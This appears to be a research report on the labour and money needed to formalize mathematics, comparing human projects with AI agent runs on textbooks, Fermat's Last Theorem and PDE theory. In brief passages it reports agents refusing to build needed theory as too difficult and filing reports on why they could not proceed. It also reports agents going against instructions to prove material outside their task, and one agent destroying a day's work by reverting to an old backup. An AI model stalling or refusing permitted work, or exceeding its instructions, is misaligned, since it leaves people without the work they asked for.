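| Kilobytes per page | 3 | The size of a typical page |
| De Bruijn factor | 4 | Wiedijk's own measurements |
| Person-years per megabyte of formal text | 2.5 | The midpoint of two projects |

$$12 \times 400 \times 3 \times 4 \times \frac{2.5}{1024} \approx 140$$

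The 4,800 textbook pages come to about 14 megabytes, which become 56 megabytes of formal text. At 2.5 person-years per megabyte, writing the formal text takes 140 person-years.

The last factor combines two measurements. A team in Nijmegen that formalized the fundamental theorem of algebra wrote one megabyte in about 3 person-years. In the Mizar library, an average article was 70 kilobytes long and took about a month to write and another half a month to revise later. The Mizar figures come to 1.8 person-years per megabyte, which Wiedijk rounds to 2.

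Each subject would take about 12 person-years, the work of six PhD students who each spend two years formalizing. At two years each, the five PhD theses that came directly out of the Kepler project would account for 10 of its 20 person-years, so the two estimates are at least compatible. Wiedijk's rate is 34 pages per person-year, about twice the Kepler rate and less than a sixth of Avigad's speed on good days.

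Since the formula is a product, doubling any one factor doubles the answer to 280 person-years, and doubling two gives 560. Errors in different factors can also cancel. If the size of a page is about right and each of the other four factors is independently too high or too low by a factor of two, the typical combined error is a factor of four, which gives a range from 35 to 560 person-years.

The de Bruijn factor and the writing speed are not independent. A proof language that produces long files may also let people write them faster, as Carneiro's work in Metamath shows, so a planner should take both numbers from the same system. The formula also uses Wiedijk's factor of 4, which is close to his ratios for *compressed* files, although the file sizes here are uncompressed. His three uncompressed ratios average about 5, which would raise the estimate to 176 person-years.

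Wiedijk himself warns of a much larger error. The Jordan curve theorem says that a closed loop that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A textbook on complex analysis might use it in a few lines without proof, and his formula predicts less than one day of work for five lines of a textbook. Mizar users had been formalizing the theorem since 1992 and still had not finished after writing about 30 articles, which Wiedijk puts at around 4 person-years.

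A few cases like this would not change the formula's total much, since doubling it would take 35 gaps of 4 person-years each, or about three per textbook. People can also work around such gaps. Wiedijk thought the Mizar group would probably have finished already if it had chosen a more abstract proof. Hales completed a proof in HOL Light a few years later, and the Kepler project needed only a special case of the theorem.

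### Mathlib as a test of the forecast

Wiedijk compared his planned library with the one Mizar users had already built, whose 700 articles had taken about 90 person-years. At 70 kilobytes each, the articles came to 48 megabytes, nearly the size he was proposing. But many covered advanced topics or computer science, and nobody had worked through the undergraduate textbooks in order, so a lot of basic material was missing. The 90 person-year figure adds little support to his formula, because 700 articles at a month and a half each gives almost the same number.

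Mathlib is a better test, because its contributors set out to build one library for mathematics as a whole. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in its first two years, when it had 73 contributors and 11 maintainers. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a set of slides by a researcher at Meta, gives its size as about 2.4 million lines. If an average line has 40 characters, Wiedijk's 56 megabytes would be about 1.5 million lines, so Mathlib is now well past the size he thought sufficient.

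Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the labour in Mathlib. Applying the rates from earlier projects to its 2.4 million lines gives these totals:

| Rate | Person-years for 2.4 million lines |
|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, 25,000 lines per person-year | 96 |
| Wiedijk, 2.5 person-years per megabyte | 230 |
| seL4, 10,000 lines per person-year | 240 |

These totals cover only the writing of the present text, and contributors have rewritten much of it since. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest case, the move to a new version of Lean that was incompatible with the old one. Moving about a million lines took contributors ten months, even with a program that did much of the translation. They left more than 5,000 notes in the code marking places that needed more work, and about 1,500 remained in 2025. Contributors also constantly rename, generalize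 and reorganize existing material, and each change can break proofs elsewhere. Wiedijk's formula allows half a month of revision for every month of writing, which is probably too little for a library whose parts depend on each other this closely.

Mathlib's growth has also become roughly linear. Between 2020 and late 2025 it gained nearly 400,000 lines a year. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* describes "still only linear growth" even after AI coding agents became available. At 400,000 lines a year, another library of the size Wiedijk proposed would take almost four years.

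Reviewing is a likely reason. Every addition to Mathlib needs a maintainer's approval, even though Lean has already checked the proofs. Reviewers check whether the definitions are general enough and whether the material is in the right place and easy for others to use. Baanen and colleagues count about 30 maintainers in 2025, most of whom also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties. The library grew from about 13,000 lines per maintainer in 2019 to 63,000 in 2025. About 1,500 proposed changes were open at the time, but some were waiting for the contributor or for other changes, so reviewers may not be the only constraint. Other experienced contributors also help with reviewing. In the previous year, they approved about one in three accepted changes before a maintainer looked at them.

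This last step can take more than a year. The Carleson project's team finished the proof in July 2025 and wanted to move about 9,600 of its 35,600 lines into Mathlib. Becker and colleagues report that the transfer was still going on in September 2026, when Mathlib had accepted 111 separate contributions from the project and five more were under review.

The estimate of 140 person-years looks reasonable for formal versions of twelve undergraduate textbooks that a proof assistant accepts, though the true figure could easily be twice as high. It is too low for a library that many people can build on and that keeps working as Lean changes, because the formula leaves out most of the reviewing and maintenance. It falls even further short of the work needed for Wiedijk's own goal of making formalization routine. According to the Meta slides, most current research still needs "prohibitive preparatory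 work" before anyone can formalize it, and Mathlib has large gaps in differential geometry despite its size.

A team could also formalize much less. In *blow-up factor*, part of a mailing-list discussion of how much longer formal proofs are than ordinary ones, Wehr (2018) argued that someone who wants to settle a dispute about a proof does not need to formalize the lemmas that nobody disputes. Wehr calls doing so "just perfectionism", as long as the proof assistant can state those lemmas clearly. A safety team that assumed the textbook theorems would need only a small fraction of 140 person-years for its library, but it would run the same risk as the formalizers who assumed Roth's theorem.

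### How far the record can guide a new project

Almost every figure above comes from a finished project. Teams rarely publish how much work went into projects they abandoned, so the averages are probably too optimistic. One exception is UCLA Secure Unix, a 1970s attempt to verify an operating system. Its team spent 5 person-years and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs, so a progress report based on the specification would have made the project look nearly done.

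Teams also differ in what they count. The seL4 total includes 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries, which is nearly half of it. The total for the prime number theorem includes time that students spent learning Isabelle. Hales does not say whether the 20 person-years for Kepler include the libraries of geometry and analysis that John Harrison built for HOL Light, many of them under the project's influence.

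Experts led all six projects, and several had written the tools or libraries they used, but less experienced people also contributed. On the prime number theorem, Avigad worked with a student who had just finished his third year of university and another who had just graduated. The Carleson blueprint let people with no training in the field prove individual lemmas. This suggests that a new project could recruit from a wider group than the author lists imply, provided a few experts first break the mathematics into small enough pieces.

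Most of the recorded projects are in pure mathematics. seL4 is the only engineered system in the table, and its proof is about memory, pointers and lists, with no differential equations or probability. Carleson's theorem is probably the closest of the six to the analysis behind a noisy controller. Among the projects with both line and page counts, it had the most formal lines per page, except for Kepler, whose 500,000 lines also verify computer programs.

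## What AI systems have formalized, how fast and at what price

Among the older projects with a measurable rate, the fastest team wrote at most about 50,000 lines of formal text per person-year. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, one AI agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology. An agent is a language model that repeatedly edits files, runs a program such as a proof assistant, and reads the error messages. Later in 2026, groups of agents formalized whole textbooks and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into formal text, researchers call it autoformalization.

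### A single agent and a topology textbook

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a formalization based on 241 pages of James Munkres's topology textbook. Urban used Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, with a small library of set theory and number systems by Chad Brown. The AI agent was mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, running in the company's coding tool Codex.

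Urban gave the agent a file of rules: leave the trusted library alone, make numbered backups, keep a list of unproved theorems, and favour the major theorems over easy exercises. Whenever the agent's window had not changed for 60 seconds, a script sent it the same short prompt to reread the rules and keep working. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. He wrote some of the rules after mishaps. For example, the agent has to justify any backup shorter than the one before because it once lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, by going back to an old version.

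The longest proof, at 10,369 lines, is the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, which gives conditions for extending a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space. The textbook's proof sums an infinite series of functions, but the convergence theory this requires comes eight sections later in the book. At first the agent wrote out the terms of the series one by one, and in almost four hours the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 with little progress. Then it developed the missing theory, placed it before the theorem and finished the proof. Even a small gap in prerequisites within a single textbook wasted thousands of lines.

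Urban puts the cost at about $100, half a month's subscription at $200 a month. He also ran a tool that calculates what the same tokens would cost if bought directly, and its total rose by roughly $890 over about three days. At that rate, two weeks would cost about $4,000, or 40 times what he paid. He wonders whether AI companies are subsidizing subscribers or overcharging everyone else. He reached the subscription's usage limit in both weeks, so a large project would have to budget for the higher price.

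By 4 January the project had 160,000 lines, including earlier work, and covered a large part of the book. A follow-up by Urban and others, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), covered all 39 sections in 85,472 lines, with no gaps in the proofs, and took 24 active days. About 83% of the interaction with the model was automatic. People stepped in mainly when the model piled up tactics or picked only easy goals.

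### Statements first, proofs second

*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in two stages. In the first, it writes every definition and theorem statement in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, in place of each proof. It corrects these statements until the whole project compiles. In the second stage, it freezes the statements and replaces the placeholders with proofs. It keeps a change only if Lean then reports fewer errors, or the same number of errors with fewer placeholders left.

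In about three weeks the system turned 479 pages into 153,853 lines. The amount of formal text per page varied widely:

| Source | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiří Lebl's *Real Analysis* | 312 | 34,327 | 110 |
| First part of R. T. Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* | 140 | 105,682 | 755 |
| Sections of research papers | 27 | 13,844 | 513 |

On samples from the three sources, the full system filled all the placeholders, while a version limited to one attempt per proof filled between 45% and 64%.

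The models ran in Codex without human help on the proofs. Before the second stage, an expert compared each of the 875 theorem statements with the source, and all passed. Wang and colleagues measure computing effort by how often Lean checked a file, which helps compare versions of their system but can't be converted into dollars.

### How a multi-agent run works

One agent can do only one thing at a time, and its memory of a long session is limited. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, organized about 30,000 agents in the way that software companies organize programmers. Most of the team works at Meta, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. In one week they formalized Darij Grinberg's textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which has more than 500 pages. The work went through these steps:

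1. A language model picks out the main definitions and theorems in each chapter. These 340 target statements are the measure of success. Minor lemmas don't count.
2. A sketcher agent takes a chapter and writes its definitions and theorems in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
3. A prover agent takes one theorem and works on its own copy of the project. If the statement is wrong or a lemma is missing, it can fix the problem or file an issue, which is a short text file describing what someone needs to do.
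4. Two reviewer agents read the result. One compares the formal statements with the book, and the other looks at naming, documentation and duplicated code. Each can approve the work, ask for changes or reject it.
5. Approved work joins a queue. The system merges it into the shared project only if it fits with everything merged since and the whole project still compiles. If not, it goes back to the agent that wrote it.
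6. Maintainer agents work through the filed issues, some of which involve reorganizing several files. Other agents look for duplicated code, close finished issues and track the remaining targets.

The result was about 130,000 lines of Lean with proofs of all the target theorems. Most merged changes were around 100 lines long, which kept them easy to review.

Coordination was harder than the mathematics. Three chapters defined the same data type separately. When an agent moved the definition to a shared file, one chapter already had 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents proved the two versions equivalent instead of replacing one. The queue for changes became a bottleneck because a change often no longer fitted the project by the time it reached the front. When the rules required agents to document every obstacle, some agents became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats",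 which wrote reports on why they could not proceed.

The researchers watched the run, changed prompts and added roles a few times, and occasionally paused all work while separate agents reported on what was blocking the remaining targets. They chose not to study the proofs, but they spot-checked important statements.

They had also chosen a book that was convenient to formalize. Its proofs are complete and depend on few outside results, and Mathlib contained the necessary background but little of the book itself. They point out that the textbooks in the M2F run overlap considerably with Mathlib, which makes the combinatorics run a cleaner test of writing new material. But the run hardly tests how well such a system works when Mathlib lacks many of the prerequisites.

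### Where $200 a page comes from

The agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. They read far more than they wrote because a model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. At the prices implied by the totals, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, reading cost $416,000 and writing cost $14,000, for a total of $430,000.

The actual bill was lower, because AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently read and stored, a practice known as caching. The logs did not record how much the run saved this way, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated it. They assume that every conversation has $T$ turns of equal length. Processing and storing a new token costs three times the normal reading price, and each rereading costs a tenth of it. The ratio of the reading cost with caching to the cost without it is then

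$$\frac{0.05T^2+3.05T}{0.5T^2+0.5T}.$$

The average conversation had 54.8 turns, which gives a ratio of about 0.21. Reading therefore cost about $86,000 and writing cost $14,000, for a total of $100,000. That is $200 for each of the 500 pages, or about $300 for each of the 340 targets.

Engineering reviewers averaged 13 turns per conversation and maintainers 126, and caching saves more in long conversations. Calculating the ratio separately for each role gives a total of about $91,000, so using a single ratio matters little. A bigger risk is that cached text expires, so text for agents that sat waiting or restarted may have been billed at full price more often than the formula assumes.

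Gloeckle and colleagues expect that the same method could cost 3 to 10 times less even without a better model, for three reasons. First, they were still fixing the software during the run, and technical failures or restarts cut off agents that had used about half of the tokens. Second, agents went against instructions by trying to prove exercises and theorems that the book only cites, and at one point they began building the theory behind a formula for counting domino tilings. Third, the system kept restarting agents whose tasks depended on unfinished work, because it did not track which tasks had to come first.

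The lower end of this range is believable because agents whose work was merged used only about a fifth of all tokens, so a run with no failed agents would have cost about a fifth as much. A tenfold saving would also require the successful agents to use fewer tokens, perhaps by skipping the exercises. If the forecast is right, a similar book would cost between $20 and $67 per page.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

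Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of number theory, most of which nobody had formalized. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days.

The proof has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 small supporting lemmas. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, more than ten times as many as in the combinatorics run. They ran on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

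Several earlier attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts, so the 11 days do not include all the work behind it.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which others, so an agent can see what to prove next without remembering the whole project. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes Lean faster, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones.

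Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Otherwise they offered encouragement and suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. The AI agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. They greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

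In one of those earlier projects, Buzzard has £1 million of British public funding over five years to formalize a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he congratulates Anthropic and explains why his work isn't over. The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument, while Buzzard is formalizing a more modern proof. He promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and the AI proof goes further than that. But he also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document through which people can explore the modern proof. The AI proof does neither, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is not in a form Mathlib would accept. It also takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

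Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million grant. Anthropic gives the number of tokens but no price. At $25 per million tokens, the price in the combinatorics run, writing six billion tokens would cost $150,000. Writing made up about a seventh of the bill in that run, so with the same proportions the Fermat run would have cost about $1.1 million. This estimate is very rough, because a stronger model probably costs more per token and the Fermat agents may have reread less. Still, it suggests that the run cost roughly as much as Buzzard's grant.

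The four largest runs on mathematical texts compare as follows.

| Run | Formal text | Calendar time | Money | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, Urban | 130,000 lines of Megalodon | 2 weeks | $100 by subscription, about $4,000 at direct prices | Wrote the rules, sometimes chose the next theorem |
| Analysis, Wang and colleagues | 153,853 lines of Lean | About 3 weeks | – | Compared theorem statements with the sources |
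| Combinatorics, Gloeckle and colleagues | 130,000 lines of Lean | 1 week | About $100,000 | Repaired the software, adjusted prompts, spot-checked statements |
| Fermat, Anthropic | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | Perhaps $1.1 million, estimated from tokens | Stated the theorem, suggested priorities |

### Smaller jobs and new results

Formalizing a single theorem can be cheap. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) report an average of about $5 per problem for 32 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest. They also used a $200 subscription, so the price at direct rates may be much higher.

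Their system, Theo, also formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, including one in learning theory. When Mathlib lacks a concept, Theo defines it and then tries to prove well-known facts about it. If these attempts fail, the definition may be wrong, and Theo tries again. For five of the papers, Theo, like the formalizers who needed Roth's theorem, assumed theorems from earlier work instead of proving them. It also found a gap in one published proof.

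Company-built systems have also worked on research that needs more groundwork. Gloeckle and colleagues mention that Math, Inc.'s system Gauss finished a formal proof that human experts had started about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines, or 5,000 lines per page, compared with about 260 in the combinatorics run.

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have often released formal proofs together with new mathematics. Lean's timeline lists two such announcements in August, one from OpenAI on ten research problems and one from Anthropic on the Riemann zeta function. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped establish a new bound on gaps between primes, again with a Lean proof. These formalizations check new arguments as well as old ones, and their cost is hard to separate from the cost of finding the proofs.

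### Formal proofs about software

Guaranteed-safe AI also needs proofs about programs. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean* (2026) that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

In another early project, the company Theorem had AI systems translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and formal reasoning, from the proof assistant Rocq into another, Lean. The textbook has 1,276 definitions and theorem statements, and Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how the company avoided checking every translation by hand. For each Rocq statement, a tool called rocq-dove generates what an AI system must prove to show that its translation is correct. The AI system writes the Lean version, and a second tool converts it back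 into Rocq. The AI system must then prove in Rocq that the result is equivalent to the original. People need to review rocq-dove only once, however many statements it handles.

The AI systems translated 1,237 statements without help. The other 39 depended on six very hard ones, which people solved in about 15 hours, and the AI systems then finished the rest. Here too, the task had to be broken up, because a model never succeeded when it had to handle more than nine connected statements at once. Gross, who led the project, warns in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (2026) that the strict test favours translations that copy the structure of the Rocq original over ones that a Lean user would naturally write.

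In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem reported a much larger project on software in real use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests popular software. One of the properties is that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't assume that the compiler translated the program correctly.

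*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs in total, or about 1.5 million per library, which is seven times the length of the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of how much the proofs guarantee. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas a library proved never to crash can still give wrong answers. Even so, these proofs come close to Ammann's first target for Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity.

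### How to calculate a speed-up

Theorem says that AI made the *Logical Foundations* work 350 times faster, measured in hours of human labour. It estimates that the proofs would have taken people 2.5 person-years without AI, which is 5,200 hours at 40 hours a week. With AI, people spent 15 hours, which gives a ratio of 347.

The 15 hours are a record of work done, but the 2.5 person-years are an estimate. Theorem looked at past verification projects, including seL4, and found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. It says that it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. The published figure fits the 6,000 lines of the original Rocq statements much better. The choice makes an enormous difference:

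| What the 2,558 lines per person-year apply to | Human baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 lines of Rocq statements | 2.3 person-years | 325 |
| 25,000 lines of Lean translation | 9.8 person-years | 1,360 |
| 215,000 lines of proof | 84 person-years | 11,700 |

The rate counts lines of program, not lines of proof, so the last row uses it incorrectly. The published figure is close to the most cautious of the three. But a rate from operating systems and compilers may not apply to textbook exercises at all.

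The 15 hours also leave out the time spent building rocq-dove and the software that ran the agents. Suppose that this took one person-year. People would have needed an estimated 2.75 person-years for the whole project, including translation, so the speed-up would be less than 3. Reusing the tools across ten projects of this size, with 15 hours of human help on each, would raise the overall speed-up to about 26.

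Human baselines are usually estimates because almost nobody pays experts to repeat a job that a machine has done. Comparing the AI system with people on a job they have already finished is also difficult, because their formal proofs may be online and the system could have learned from them or copied them. People would also write different proofs, probably much shorter ones, so the length of the AI's output is a poor guide to how long they would take.

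Savings in labour can differ widely from savings in calendar time or money. Judging by the older projects, people would have needed between 2.3 person-years (at Avigad's best pace) and 33 (at the Kepler team's rate per page) to formalize the combinatorics textbook. If a person-year costs $100,000, that work would have cost between $230,000 and $3.3 million, or about 2 to 33 times the $100,000 spent on the AI run. Gloeckle and colleagues say only that the run cost no more than a human team would have.

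Ten people dividing the work perfectly would need 12 to 170 weeks, so the system was 12 to 170 times as fast in calendar time as they would be. Compared with twenty people, its advantage would be half as large. Nobody can calculate how much labour the system saved, because the seven researchers did not report how long they spent building and supervising it.

The combinatorics run produced as many lines as Urban's single agent did, in half the time, but cost about 25 times as much at direct prices. The comparison is loose because the combinatorics book is more advanced, the combinatorics system reviewed every change, and the two runs used different proof assistants.

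The AI run on Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, which is certainly much faster in calendar time than Buzzard's project, but it may have saved very little money if the rough estimate of $1.1 million is right. Buzzard's five years are 166 times as long as the AI run, but that ratio is not a real speed-up, because his project is unfinished, follows a different proof and has to produce other things as well.

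## Which applied subjects are missing, and how hard they have proved

Most of the prices and speeds above come from topology, combinatorics and number theory. Guaranteed-safe AI needs differential equations, random processes and control theory, which few people had tried to formalize on a large scale before 2026. Between April and October of that year, AI agents worked through textbooks on probability and partial differential equations, and several groups of mathematicians used AI to write formal proofs about the equations that describe heat and fluids.

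### ATLAS by subject

The widest comparison comes from ATLAS, a Lean library based on 26 freely available textbooks and lecture notes, which a team at Meta and several universities released in May 2026. AI agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 spent about a week on each book, and people gave them a little general advice at most once a day. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* reports that the agents completed 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3%, in about 484,000 lines of Lean.

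A statement counts as complete if AI judges accept it as faithful to the book and its own proof has no unjustified gap. It can still rely on a lemma whose proof is unfinished, and the agents could assume results that a book states without proof. A safety proof needs every result it relies on to be proved, so the usable share of the library is probably lower than 71.3%.

The team also published the computing effort for each book, in tokens weighted by typical prices. A token counts as 1 when the model first reads it, 0.1 when the model rereads it from storage, and 5 when the model writes it. Dividing a book's total by its number of completed statements gives a second measure of difficulty.

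| Book | Completed | Share | Million tokens per completed statement | Lines per completed statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | 99% | 3 | 13 |
| High-dimensional statistics | 65 of 73 | 89% | 15 | 488 |
| Probability | 84 of 100 | 84% | 38 | 98 |
| Partial differential equations | 86 of 105 | 82% | 35 | 241 |
| Differential analysis | 88 of 113 | 78% | 133 | 269 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 22 of 36 | 61% | 113 | 361 |
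| Geometry of manifolds | 40 of 72 | 56% | 172 | 410 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 74 of 185 | 40% | 613 | 684 |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 71% | 64 | 169 |

The agents did better on the applied books than on the others. They completed 257 of 314 statements (82%) in partial differential equations, probability, statistics and optimization, using an average of 37 million tokens per statement. In the other 22 books, they completed 70% and used an average of 67 million tokens per statement. The book on Lie groups, which are continuous families of symmetries, accounted for a quarter of all the tokens. Excluding it lowers the average for the other books to 51 million, which is still higher than for the applied books.

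This doesn't mean that applied mathematics is easier, because the book on partial differential equations is an introduction and the one on Lie groups is much more advanced. A book's level seems to matter more than its subject. The ATLAS team lists algebra among Mathlib's strengths and partial differential equations among its large gaps, yet the agents completed twice as large a share of the introductory book as of the Lie groups book. Even in neighbouring subjects, a statement took 17 million tokens in the course on differential geometry and 172 million in the one on the geometry of manifolds, so one textbook is a poor guide to how hard a whole subject is to formalize.

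Ranking by line count instead of tokens would give a different order. The statistics book has the second-longest formal text per statement in the table, but only real analysis took fewer tokens.

### Why the runs stopped early

The ATLAS team didn't finish any of the books. It stopped each run when further successes began to take exponentially more computing, and spent the money on other books. The remaining statements often needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book developed. Agents sometimes refused to build such theory. For example, they often argued that it was too difficult to develop differential forms, the objects that people integrate over curved surfaces.

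The averages in the table are too low for the unfinished statements, because those are the hard ones. For a short combinatorics course by Richard Stanley, one run had completed 36 of the 39 target statements (92%) by the time it had used 1.2 billion tokens. The final count for that course is 37 statements for 1.44 billion tokens. If both figures come from the same run, the last statement completed took up to 240 million tokens, about seven times the average for the first 36.

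The effect on a budget could be large. If each of the 19 unfinished statements on partial differential equations took 20% more tokens than the one before, starting just above the average of 35 million for the first 86, together they would take about 6.4 billion tokens. That is more than twice the 3 billion that the first 86 took. The 20% is only an illustration, but it shows that scaling up the published cost by 105/86 could greatly underestimate the total.

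The team gives no total in dollars. At $5 per million tokens, the price of input tokens in the combinatorics run described earlier, ATLAS would have cost about $916,000, or about $224 for each of its roughly 4,100 pages. That is close to the $200 a page of the earlier run, although that run finished all its targets. The book on partial differential equations would have cost about $15,000, or $109 a page.

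ATLAS provides direct evidence about only some of the ten subjects. None of its 26 books is about control theory, hybrid systems, numerical analysis, Markov decision processes or imprecise probability, and its probability course is no substitute for one on stochastic calculus.

### Elliptic equations in Lean

In October 2025 Moritz Doll, who had formalized one kind of Sobolev space in Lean, wrote that nobody could yet use Lean to prove non-trivial results about the solutions of partial differential equations. Six months later, *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (Armstrong and Kempe, 2026) described a formal proof of a major theorem in the subject.

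Suppose that the wall of the chemical tank is a patchwork of metal and insulation, so that its conductivity $a(x)$ jumps from point to point. Once the temperature $u$ has settled down, it satisfies

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\,\nabla u)=0.$$

De Giorgi, Nash and Moser showed that the temperature $u$ is continuous inside the wall even if the conductivity jumps sharply from point to point, as long as it stays between two positive limits. Their theory also bounds the temperature difference between nearby points $x$ and $y$ by a multiple of $|x-y|^\alpha$ for some positive $\alpha$. An engineer could use such a bound to limit what the temperature can be at points between two sensors.

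Where the conductivity jumps, the temperature may have no derivative in the ordinary sense, so mathematicians use a weaker one. A function $g$ is the weak derivative of $u$ in direction $i$ if

$$\int u\,\partial_i\varphi = -\int g\,\varphi$$

for every smooth function $\varphi$ that vanishes near the boundary. Sobolev spaces consist of functions that have weak derivatives of limited size. Mathlib had nothing suitable for a bounded region such as a wall, so Armstrong and Kempe had to build that theory first. It alone took about 20,000 lines.

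Language models wrote much of the code under close supervision. Armstrong and Kempe supplied detailed plans of the proofs and stepped in whenever the work stalled. They do not report their hours. Their account of the difficulties is more useful for an estimate, because none of the mathematics was new:

- A textbook proof cuts off part of the solution, multiplies it by a smooth function, and puts the result into the equation in a single line. To justify that line, the project needed a chain rule for weak derivatives, a lemma about cutting functions off, and a careful passage to the limit.
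- Mathlib treats two functions as the same if they differ only on a set of measure zero. Moving between a function and its class made Lean do so much checking that it could exceed its own limits. The project therefore rebuilt the results it needed for ordinary functions.
- Mathlib's main inequality holds on the whole of space, while the theorem is about a ball. Extending a function beyond the ball is a classical step, but it became one of the longest parts of the supporting library.

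A second library followed in September. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) proves that a broad class of steady-state equations has solutions when the boundary values are fixed, and that these solutions are smooth inside the region if the data are smooth. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 wrote the Lean code, while Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens chose the theorems, the main definitions and the route of each proof. They list three decisions that the agents did not reach on their own, such as proving a basic inequality first on a box instead of a ball.

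Formalized results about what happens at the boundary of a region are still largely missing. They matter a great deal for a heated tank, because heat enters and leaves through the wall. The usual tool is integration by parts with a boundary term, which relates what happens inside a region to the flow through its surface. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens report that Mathlib has no such result. The nearest one they found, in a separate library of differential geometry, still assumes that its boundary term equals the surface integral.

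By October, mathematicians were producing formalizations along with new papers in this subject. *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (2026) extends the same theory, and AI agents formalized all its results, though some only in the special cases that the main argument uses. Claude Opus 5.5 directed the work, and two GPT-6 models wrote most of the code. The agents could build on Mathlib and an existing library, CoarseGraining.

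### Navier–Stokes and reuse

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that a smoothly forced fluid, starting at rest, can reach infinite speed in finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

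The code is public, so others can inspect it and reuse parts of it. It includes some fairly general tools, such as a bound on the Fourier coefficients of a smooth periodic function, but the agents shaped much of it to fit one proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared several of its lemmas with those in the written paper. In one lemma, the written version bounds $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean version needs $m+5$. The weaker bound was enough for OpenAI's theorem, but anyone who needs the stronger one will have to prove it in Lean.

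A theorem about how solutions break down is also of limited use to an engineer, who first needs to know that the model has a solution. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* is more useful because it proves that weak solutions exist for all time, in ordinary space and in a periodic box. It does not prove that they are unique, so a safety proof built on it would have to cover every solution with the same initial state. The Next Web reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published further Lean proofs in September for related equations, including those for fluid flow without viscosity.

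### Proofs about numerical programs

The Lean projects above prove theorems about exact real numbers. A computer that simulates a tank rounds its numbers and advances time in discrete steps, so a guarantee about the simulation needs separate proofs about the rounding error and the error from the time steps. People wrote such proofs by hand long before AI could help, mainly in Isabelle and Rocq (then called Coq).

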